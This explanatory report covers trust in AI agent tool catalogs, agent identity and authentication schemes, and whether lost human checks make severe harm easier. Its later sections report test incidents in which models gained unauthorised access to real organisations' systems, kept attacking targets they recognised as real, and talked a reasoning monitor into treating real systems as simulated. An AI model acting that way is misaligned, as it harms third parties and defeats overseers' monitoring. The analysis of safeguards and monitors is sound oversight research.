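A publisher or catalog can sign a tool so that the agent's software can detect any later change. The software can also lock the version, so it keeps using the copy somebody checked until that person accepts a new one. If a server runs on the publisher's computer, the software can lock only its address and tool descriptions, because the publisher can change the program at any time.

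Kraishan recommends that agents' software require fresh consent when a server moves to a new host. This would produce few requests. A company using 25 of the servers with several versions would have seen about one such move in the eleven months of data. Requiring consent for every changed description would be more of a burden, since more than a third of the servers changed theirs at least once.

Locking a tool to one version also blocks security fixes until somebody accepts the update, and it fails if the tool fetches other software that isn't locked. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of skills that depend on other software left at least one of those dependencies open to change. As of June 2026, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it. Version locking would clearly have revealed the 370 moves, but it is unclear whether people would have examined them before clicking "accept".

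### Automatic scanning

Most large skill catalogs now rely on scanning because it is fast and keeps the catalog open to anyone. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors on 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones, most of which the researchers had generated themselves. The best detector caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, flagged almost no harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

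False alarms add up here, as they do when websites try to detect agents. In a catalog of 10,000 skills of which 0.3% are malicious, the same error rates would give roughly these results:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught, out of 30 | Harmless skills flagged, out of 9,970 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 30 | 2,335 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 26 | 1,545 |
| VirusTotal | 6 | 10 |

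Reviewing every skill that Sentry's scanner flagged would take a person almost 200 hours, at five minutes per skill. A catalog that removed all the flagged skills without review would lose nearly a quarter of its legitimate entries.

VirusTotal did much better on 703 malicious skills from real catalogs, catching 87.9%. Most of these skills delivered known kinds of malware, which antivirus programs recognise. VirusTotal could therefore have stopped most of the attacks seen so far. Attackers who put the harmful part into plain instructions would get past it more easily.

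Different scanners also find different things, so a catalog with only one would miss much of what the others look for. ClawHub ran three scanners on its 67,453 skills, and 82% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one of them. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and excessive access, flagged 7% of those but 75% of the ones ClawHub rated merely suspicious. These figures don't measure accuracy, because an AI model decides the final rating after seeing the scanners' results.

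Catalogs also set very different thresholds for flagging skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the catalogs' own scans marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When almost half the entries carry a warning, users have little reason to avoid any one of them. Scans also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in these three catalogs.

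### Company allowlists

An allowlist is a company's list of the tools its agents can use. The agents' software refuses everything else. An allowlist restores the main part of procurement, because somebody has to look at a tool before any agent uses it. Stone and colleagues recommend that each tool have an owner, a registration record, an approved purpose, tested behaviour and a plan for retiring it.

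Reviewing tools causes delays, which grow with the number of tools. Stone and colleagues report that the software company SAP released 2,400 skills in the first quarter of 2026. At an hour each, reviewing them all would take one person more than a year. It would be more sensible for a company to approve a trusted supplier's tools as a group, but it would then rely on the supplier's own checks. If reviews take weeks, staff may also connect tools on their own, as they once bought software without telling the procurement department.

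By definition, an allowlist would have kept a company's agents away from the malicious ClawHub skills unless a reviewer had approved one of them. It would be more informative to know how often reviewers approve bad tools, but the catalog studies don't measure this. A reviewer who considers three new tools a month shouldn't get the fatigue that constant approval prompts cause. The shop's owner doesn't have time to review even that many, but could limit the agent to tools from a directory that an AI company reviews. The owner would then depend on that company's judgement and lose access to many small tools.

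### Permissions for each tool

Skills have a field where the publisher can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. The field looks like a phone app's list of permissions, but it removes prompts rather than restricting access, and tools not on the list remain available. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, only 12.7% of the skills with a readable header used the field. Of those, 59% listed less than the skill could do, and 39% listed something the skill didn't need, which removes prompts for no reason. Publishers can't use the field to declare access to passwords.

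Enforced permissions would be far more useful and limit carelessly written tools as well as malicious ones. An invoice skill that could read only the orders folder and had no internet access couldn't send the shop's customer list anywhere. But half of the skills in the sample appeared able to run commands on the computer. Permission to run any command includes nearly every other permission, yet a skill may not work without it. Developers may also request more permissions than they need, as phone app developers tend to do.

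Until agents' software enforces such limits, a catalog could work out a skill's abilities from its files rather than ask the publisher. Seven in ten skills had at least one powerful ability, which is too many for people to review. But Pandey and colleagues found that only 628 of the 6,309 skills could read private data, take in material from strangers and send information out. An attacker who plants instructions in that material could use such a skill to steal the data, even if its publisher is honest. A catalog could have a person read those 628 before listing them, and list most of the others without delay.

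## Identifying the person or company behind an agent

Suppose the small shop's web application now takes orders, and 1,000 of its customers use agents run by one AI company. Three of those customers pay with stolen cards. All 1,000 customers' requests come from the AI company's computers, so blocking those computers would also turn away 997 honest customers. The shop could complain to the AI company, but the shop may not be able to say which user is responsible.

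Cloudflare, which many websites pay to filter their traffic, described this problem on 5 November 2026. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's view that websites bear the cost when somebody disputes an agent's order or misuses a password. Cloudflare's examples are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, personal agents that run on a company's computers instead of the user's. VPNs also hide a visitor's own connection, but websites could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Cloudflare expects this to stop working once agents make most visits, though it gives no date. Even so, websites new to Cloudflare since 15 September have blocked agents by default on pages with ads, according to CHEQ, which sells bot protection.

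### Four questions about an agent

A website's operator might want to know which software is making a request, which company runs it, which user it serves, and what that user allowed, but rarely needs all four answers. To slow down a program that sends too many requests, the operator only has to recognise the same program each time. To settle a dispute over an order, a shop needs to know who the customer was and what they had agreed to.

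Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, much as a theatre can check a ticket without asking for a name.

Researchers raised these questions before most current agents existed. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have its own identifier. An investigator could then find out whom to contact about a malfunctioning system. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) placed identifiers within a wider set of shared systems for tracing agents' actions to users and for detecting and repairing harm. The schemes now in use or under development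 answer narrower questions:

| Scheme | Which software? | Which company? | Which user? | What did the user allow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (signed web requests) | Yes, if each agent has its own keys and web address | A web address, sometimes a domain | No | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, for approved agents | Yes, through Visa's registry | A customer the shop may already know | Only what the agent reports |
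| Cloudflare's hashed user identifier | No | No | An account on one website | No |
| "Know your agent" checks | Yes, if the agent presents evidence | Yes, with the same condition | Sometimes | Yes, if the agent carries a permission |
| Personhood credentials | No | No | A real person, without a name | No |
| ERC-8004 public register | An entry that anyone can create | A blockchain address | No | No |

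### One signed request

Bots have traditionally identified themselves by giving a name in each request or by using known network addresses. Any program can copy another's name, and Cloudflare notes that agents often give the name of the Chrome browser. Network addresses are harder to fake, but they change over time, and several companies may share one.

Web Bot Auth replaces both with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. They work for Cloudflare and Google. If a customer's agent visits the shop to look at a price, the process goes like this:

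1. Beforehand, the AI company creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its website.
2. The agent prepares its request and signs the shop's domain name and the directory's address. The signed data also include the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the directory's address.
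4. The shop's server, or a company such as Cloudflare in front of it, fetches the directory unless it has a recent copy.
5. The server picks the key with the matching fingerprint, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. If everything matches, the server can attribute the request to the directory's address. The shop then decides whether to admit it, limit it or turn it away.

Until step 5 succeeds, the address is only a claim, and the shop must not base any decision on it. The server must also look for the key only among those saved for that address. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at their own address, then use it to sign a request that gives the AI company's address. A server that searched all its saved keys would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the AI company.

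A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorised the visit. The draft's example signature is valid for about three hours and covers the website's name but not the page or the action. Anyone who copies it in that time can attach it to a different request to the same shop, such as an order instead of a price check. An encrypted connection makes copying difficult. Agents can also sign the page, the action and the contents, but Meunier and Major leave this extra signing optional.

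A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The AI company can remove the key from its directory, but websites keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

Web Bot Auth also can't help the shop separate the three fraudulent customers from the other 997. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because websites could then use it to track people. The AI company's signature therefore looks the same whichever customer the agent serves. Cloudflare's "signed agents" have the same limitation. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, users direct these agents, but the platform hosting them signs the requests.

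### Who decides which signatures count

Anybody with a website can publish a key and start signing, and agents don't have to register with each site they visit. This helps small developers. But a signature from an unknown address doesn't mean much to a shop, so many websites will probably rely on somebody else's list of good agents.

Cloudflare keeps such a list. Agent Community, a site for agent developers, objects that developers have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic drops off. An agent with 50 users could sign every request correctly and still not qualify. Cloudflare has some reason to set a minimum, since it can't judge an agent it has hardly seen, but a new agent can't build up traffic on websites that admit only listed agents. Websites could avoid this by giving unknown signers a low limit and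 raising it as they behave well. The protocol suits this approach because an agent keeps the same address when it changes keys.

A place on the list doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that identifying a visitor doesn't establish whether a website should let it in. Cloudflare has accepted part of this criticism. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces a system that keeps checking whether listed bots follow each website's published rules for bots and slow down when told they are sending too many requests. These checks cover how a bot treats websites, so an agent could pass them all while buying things its user never wanted. A dishonest operator whose agent fails them can also start again at a new web address.

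### Visa's approved agents

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from other bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to check an agent's signature with its public key, as in Web Bot Auth. The protocol's main addition is a registry of agents Visa has approved, so a merchant learns more from the signature than it would from an unknown web address.

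The agent also sends information that Web Bot Auth lacks. VentureBeat lists three kinds: whether the agent is visiting to look at a product or buy it, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and optional payment details. The merchant could use the account information to give a returning customer their usual discount. Lohe and Allen write in *Securing agentic commerce* that Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly and, like Visa's protocol, uses Web Bot Auth to recognise the agent. Mastercard has merchants test whether they can link an agent's visit to an existing customer account and apply loyalty rewards.

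According to Legal Context Protocol, a separate project that has analysed Visa's design, the customer and payment details are signed with the same secret key as the request. If so, the shop can tell from the signatures that an approved agent named a certain customer, but not that the customer agreed to this order. A hijacked agent with access to the key could also sign false details. A signed mandate would be better evidence of the customer's agreement.

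If many shops admit only agents that Visa has approved, a developer whom Visa turns down would lose access to much of online shopping. Mastercard's rival scheme limits Visa's power somewhat, but a small developer might then need Visa's approval, Mastercard's approval and a place on Cloudflare's list. Shops benefit from having somebody to complain to, and Visa has a commercial reason to drop an agent that causes many disputes.

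### Blocking one user of a shared agent

Cloudflare's November proposal addresses the three fraudulent customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that prevent websites from seeing the user. One control it offers websites is a hashed user identifier, which lets a site act against one account without affecting the agent's other users.

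A hash is a scrambled code computed from text. The same text always gives the same code, but the code doesn't reveal the text. Cloudflare introduced hashed user IDs in its service against account abuse, defining them as hashes of usernames, computed separately for each domain. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard that was using these IDs by October to help security teams trace suspicious accounts. If the November control works the same way, the shop could block the three IDs linked to fraud, and the other 997 customers could keep using the same agent.

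Because each domain has its own codes, the shop and a bookshop couldn't recognise a shared customer by comparing codes. This protects privacy, but it also lets someone the shop has blocked keep using the bookshop. Cloudflare generates the codes for both, so its customers have to trust it not to link them.

The identifier depends on a username, so the shop would learn which account to block, but not who is behind it. The identifier can't distinguish guests who buy without signing in, and a fraudster can get a new one by opening another account. If a thief uses a customer's stolen password, blocking the identifier also locks out the customer.

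Cloudflare wants a more lasting solution and has announced a coalition on "trusted agent delegation" to take the subject to standards bodies. Its guiding rule is that a user and a website should keep their relationship and their duties to each other when an intermediary acts between them. The agent's operator should also be accountable, since an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once. Cloudflare hasn't named the members, so it is hard to tell whether the large AI companies will cooperate. Their information would help most, because they know which of their users gave each instruction.

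### "Know your agent" checks

Banks have to know their customers, and some companies now use the phrase "know your agent" for a similar duty towards software. The term has no single technical meaning. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, gives one of the more useful definitions. Before a service carries out an important request, it should:

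- check the operator's digital signature;
- check that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid;
- apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh question to the user before anything irreversible.

If the request passes, the service acts and sends the user a receipt, so the user can challenge or undo the action. This approach covers more of the four questions than Web Bot Auth, but it needs other systems to supply the evidence, such as the permission, which might come from a delegation token or a purchase mandate.

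Loosemore's diagram sums up the signature check as "No signature, no entry". That rule can work for an entrance that only agents use, but not for an ordinary website, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Loosemore acknowledges that some agents act inside the user's own browser or phone, where they may look like a normal logged-in customer to the service.

Many agents without signatures are harmless. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, classes Muse and another personal agent, Instinct, as legitimate agents that don't identify themselves. Meunier and Major likewise say that a missing signature on any request is no evidence that the sender is a program, a person or somebody with something to hide. A shop that blocked every unsigned request would lose nearly all its human customers. If it blocked only those that looked automated, it would depend on detection software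 that makes mistakes.

For these agents, only Loosemore's limits on the action still work. The shop could require the account's owner to confirm any new delivery address, whether a person or an agent typed it. But if the shop emails a confirmation link and the agent can read the owner's inbox, the agent can click the link itself. A fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone is much harder for the agent to supply.

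### Proving that a real person is involved

A website may not need anybody's name if it can limit how much one person does. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The person's software uses it to create a different pseudonym for every website. A website can recognise a returning visitor, but it can't find out the visitor's name or match the pseudonym with those on other sites. Adler and colleagues also suggested that people could use the credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person.

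Suppose a concert hall sells each person at most four tickets. Without a way to link agents to their user, someone with 100 agents could buy 400. If every agent has to present its user's credential, all 100 produce the same pseudonym and can buy only four tickets in total. A ban would also last, because the person couldn't avoid it by opening a new account.

This doesn't work if people can get several credentials. If the hall accepts five issuers and somebody has a credential from each, that person can buy 20 tickets. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and those who lack documents or refuse a face or iris scan may not get one. Even a perfect credential wouldn't help the hall recover money from a fraudster, because it is meant to hide the person's name.

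Simpler anonymous tokens already exist. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, describes Privacy Pass, which lets visitors prove that they passed an earlier check, such as a CAPTCHA, without revealing which visitor they were. Websites can't link one token to the next, so they can't use them to ban anyone, though the issuer can limit how many it hands out. TechSpot (2026) reports that PACT, a related project between Cloudflare and browser makers from June 2026, would show websites that a visitor deserves admission without identifying the visitor or revealing who vouched for them.

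These designs respond to the serious objection that people would lose their anonymity if their agents were identified. Flanagan compares two records. One shows that somebody looked at several airline websites. The other shows that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An agent's instructions can reveal a person's aims and limits as well as their actions. A shared identifier would let companies combine these details across websites, even if each company received only the part it needed.

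The objection is stronger for some agents than for others. According to sysdesign-wiki, search crawlers and other large-scale bots have little need for privacy, so they can reasonably identify themselves openly. Assistants that act for individuals need a way to prove good behaviour without revealing whom they serve. Shops do have to identify some customers, for example to deliver a parcel, but that doesn't justify giving the airline and the pharmacy the same identifier.

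### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard that lists agents in public registers. It was first deployed on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. One register gives each agent a number and links it to its owner's blockchain address and a file that describes its services. Another collects ratings. The standard also provides for a register of independent checks on agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the blockchains covered by the main study of the system.

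That study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* from June 2026, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. The researchers also retrieved the linked files and looked for evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries that never linked to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
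| Entries with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

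Only about 7% of the 173,473 entries had a valid file that listed a service. The share of working agents could be lower, because a file can list a service that doesn't respond. Many of the other entries were placeholders that somebody may have reserved for later use, but few became active. Most owners who added a file after registering did so within a day.

The ratings were even less reliable. The register's own summary function takes a plain average, and the standard allows a rating to be almost any number, so an attacker can move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t* with a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

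Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this trick, but an attacker could still manipulate the average. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 could reach 90 with ten perfect ratings, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. For the median agent in the study, a single perfect rating was enough.

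An owner can't rate their own agent from the same address, but they can from a new wallet. To detect this, the researchers traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. As with the x402 payments, a shared source isn't proof, but the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion, since some groups moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels. During the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made any payment of the kind x402 uses.

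The standard's designers didn't intend the plain average to measure trust. They warn users to choose whose ratings to count, and they expect other services to judge the reviewers. The study found that such services didn't exist yet. The researchers recommend replacing the average with a median, requiring evidence of a real transaction and limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. Proof of payment alone wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest owner could circulate money among their own wallets, like the groups that Ling and colleagues found, and get a receipt for every fake rating.

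Even accurate ratings wouldn't identify who is behind an agent, because the register stores the owner's blockchain address without checking whose it is. Sometimes the address belongs to a platform that registers agents for its customers. Entries can also be transferred, so somebody could buy an entry with a good record and put different software behind it.

### Work at the IETF and NIST

Web Bot Auth is closer to becoming a common standard than the other schemes. An IETF working group has adopted Meunier and Major's draft, last updated on 1 September 2026, but the draft could still change. It deliberately does not cover who the user is or what the user allowed.

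Other IETF groups are working on those questions. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with a group that works on identity for programs running across several companies' systems. According to Flanagan, they discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters when a website needs to know which of a lead agent's subagents sent a faulty order. Another session, on how to trace an action through a chain of agents, was a preliminary meeting of the kind the IETF holds before deciding whether to start a working group.

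In February 2026, the US government's standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents and control their access. A company can do this fairly easily for its own agents because it controls both the agents and the systems they use. This is harder for a shop dealing with a stranger's agent, whose developer may not have adopted any of these standards.

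Flanagan (2026) writes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the groups overlap less than their names suggest. A shop may therefore have to combine several standards: a signature for the AI company, an account code for the customer and a signed permission for the order. Sending all three with every request would also create the detailed record of a person's affairs that Flanagan warns about. The shop could ask for less by letting any agent read its prices without identification and requiring the customer's permission only when the agent places an order.

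## What the lost checks mean for severe harm

The agent mistakes described so far are mostly cheap, such as a misspelled domain or a second database that the shop doesn't need. Severe harm is much larger in scale, for example a fraud with tens of thousands of victims or an attack that stops a hospital from treating patients. The argument that lost checks make such harm easier runs like this:

1. Large-scale harm, by an agent or by a person using agents, usually takes accounts, money, computing power and time.
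2. Getting these used to involve people or institutions that could refuse or notice.
3. Agents can now get them through steps that nobody checks.
4. Fewer parties can therefore interrupt before the harm occurs.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that no equally good check has replaced the old ones.

### Whether the premises hold

Most large crimes need resources, but there are exceptions. An agent that already manages a hospital's database can delete it without opening an account or spending money. Someone who uses a company's hosted model doesn't need to buy computing power, because the company supplies it. Time still matters, mainly because it gives other people a chance to notice. A person who took two minutes per account would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to open 10,000 accounts. Many agents working in parallel could do it in an afternoon if the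 suppliers let them.

Each of the old checks was weak, but there were many of them. Suppose a fraudster needs accounts with 60 suppliers, and each supplier has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one supplier becomes suspicious is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A single company that vouches for customers to all 60 suppliers would have to catch 70% of fraudsters to match that. But a suspicious supplier usually closes only the fraudster's account with it, while the company that vouches can cut off all 60.

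Human checks are missing mainly from small purchases. Stripe's default spending cap would cover a fraud that needs a few domains and websites, but not a project that needs thousands of chips. In May 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also still required a person to open a cloud account.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

Tests of models' hacking ability provide some evidence about who notices when an agent does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during a test, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a separate case in July, described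 in its *Incident Report*.

| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 in the first review | 122, with seven models |
| Runs that went beyond the test | 7, including one found later | 10 |
| Harm | Unauthorised access to real systems in all four incidents | Attempts against real people and organisations, but no resulting harm found |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, while reviewing old records | AISI's security team, through general monitoring |
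| Delay | Up to about seven months | About three days |

Anthropic first reported three incidents. In the most serious, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software from a model ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first review missed and staff found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

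Anthropic was able to reach two of the three victim organisations in its first report, and neither had detected anything. Some outsiders did better. The website that hosted the harmful software removed it automatically after about an hour, and in AISI's most serious case a person who maintained a software project refused an agent's malicious code. AISI acknowledges that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly, and because people were vigilant. Ordinary account checks delayed one model but didn't stop it.

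These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The testers asked the models to attack simulated systems and switched off safeguards that released models have. AISI also allowed internet access, and errors in some of its tasks made them harder. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with a testing company left the internet connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that the models hadn't "escaped".

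According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The missing safeguards matter less to who noticed this behaviour, because the organisations outside the tests had whatever defences they normally use.

### Deliberate misuse at scale

A criminal running a large fraud used to need helpers to write messages, answer victims and open accounts. Any of them could refuse, talk carelessly or go to the police. If agents do most of this work, fewer people can block or expose the scheme. Human helpers may be the most important incidental checkpoint that agents remove.

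A model can refuse to help a criminal, and its provider can close the criminal's account. These safeguards replace some of the protection that reluctant human helpers provided, but a criminal can divide the work so that each request looks harmless. For example, a polite payment reminder reads the same whether or not the debt is real. A provider that sees only the reminder has little reason to refuse, while a human helper might have learned over several weeks that none of the debts existed.

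Most controls that protect the shop's owner are useless when the owner is the criminal, who can set a high spending cap, approve every purchase and put any tool on the allowlist. Only checks by somebody else can help, such as identifying the person who funds a wallet, limiting how many domains a new customer can register or monitoring what people ask a model to do.

### An agent that gathers resources nobody authorised

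Even without any aim of its own, an agent might also acquire money, accounts or computing power that its owner never meant it to have, because they would help it finish a difficult task. Anthropic concluded that the models in its four incidents were still trying to solve their assigned exercises, and weren't pursuing other goals or evading oversight. AISI saw signs of deception in its case, but it also traced the behaviour to persistence with the assigned task.

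Relying on the model to stop itself would be unwise. One of Anthropic's models ended its attack when it identified the target as real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

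The owner's controls are much more useful in this case than against a criminal, because the owner wants them to work. A prepaid wallet limits the agent's spending, and a narrow access token stops it from renting more servers through the shop's hosting account. Free accounts are harder to control, since they never appear on a bill and can stay open after the task ends. To track them, the owner would need a list of every account the agent opened.

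### Many agents making the same error

Thousands of businesses may use agents built on the same model, so a fault in that model can affect all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 shops use such agents, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly spending $100. If the errors are independent, one shop loses $100 on an average day. Now suppose a misleading notice from a popular supplier makes all the agents fail together, and the chance of this is also 1 in 10,000 per day. This would happen about once in 27 years, but it would cost the shops $1 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm a supplier or leave thousands of shops without a service on the same day.

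No spending cap would stop this, because every shop stays within its own limit. The owners would have no warning, since each sees one ordinary purchase. Human employees can also share an error, such as when they all follow a faulty manual, but they work more slowly and some may question it. Adding more agents doesn't reliably provide that second opinion, because diffusion of responsibility can lead agents in a team to check less.

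One of Anthropic's incidents is a small example. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. All four eventually recognised that it was real, but none stopped because of it. The runs shared a faulty test as well as a model, so the model wasn't the only common cause.

Using models from several companies may give less protection than it appears to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

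### The case that larger firms now provide better checks

Human checks had limits too, and focusing on their loss can make the past look safer than it was. A clerk who opened accounts dealt with one customer at a time and might never hear about that person's purchases elsewhere. Model providers, cloud companies, card networks and payment facilitators each handle far more activity and can look for patterns in it. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million.

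Large firms can also act quickly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the incidents, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. A provider could suspend one model for all 10,000 shops in the example above, although that would also interrupt the shops' legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor for its tests that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

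A provider can also impose conditions on others. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the tests off the internet by default, tell the model what it must not touch and monitor the tests in real time. An outside tester that refuses can lose access to the model.

There is some evidence that providers' safeguards would have worked. Anthropic checked several of them against its three main incidents:

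| Safeguard | Incidents it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse in the released model Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 3 |
| The automatic reviewer in Claude Code | 2 of 3 |
| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | 2 of 3 |

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which protects it from this particular mistake. Three incidents are a very small sample, and an attack that investigators have already found is easier to recognise than one nobody expects.

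### What large firms can miss

A company can hold evidence of harm for months without looking at it. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it identifies tests run by other companies as the largest gap. The organisations that were attacked hadn't noticed anything either, so they couldn't report the attacks.

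Each large firm also sees only part of what an agent does. The model provider has the instructions but may not know whose money the agent is spending. The card network sees the payment but not the instructions, and the cloud company may know only that a customer's servers are busy. A clerk at a small supplier had far less information, but could sometimes ask the customer what the order was for.

None of this helps much if the model runs on private hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and run the models. The best of these are only months behind the leading models. The developer can't see what a private user does, withdraw the model or stop the user from removing its safeguards. Banks, domain suppliers and websites can still refuse to deal with the user, so their checks matter more.

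Relying on a few firms also makes their mistakes more serious. The same testing company built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, and all four had an internet connection that should have been closed. A faulty filter at a large model provider could let through a harmful instruction from thousands of customers, or block thousands of honest customers. Providers also earn money from heavy users, so they have some reason to give a suspicious but profitable customer the benefit of the doubt.

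### Identity checks for computing power

Someone who wants to run a large model privately but doesn't own enough hardware has to rent it, so cloud companies may be able to identify people whom no model provider can see. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew a call in December for cloud companies to be legally required to screen customers who develop AI on their systems and to report questionable behaviour. Microsoft is itself a large cloud company and could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor.

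Such a general duty is still a proposal, but US export controls already require some checks on who uses advanced chips. A 15 January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, says it should prevent people from avoiding existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre with these features:

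- It provides computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The amount it provides to such companies exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing capacity. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The rule adds together data centres that work as a single linked system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers across connected sites. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it has bought the chips. Data centres that were already serving them when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

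A data centre has to learn where its customers' parent companies are based to know whether the rule affects it, but the rule doesn't require it to identify everyone who rents a chip. The rule doesn't cover a fraudster in a country that isn't under an arms embargo, and running a model for fraud could take far fewer than 760 chips.

A general duty to identify customers would help most with deliberate misuse, because cloud companies could refuse known offenders and investigators would have a name to start from. It could also stop an agent from opening a new cloud account on its own, if the check required a live person. However, it would not stop an agent that uses its owner's existing account, or prevent harm when the agents of 10,000 honest shops all make the same mistake.

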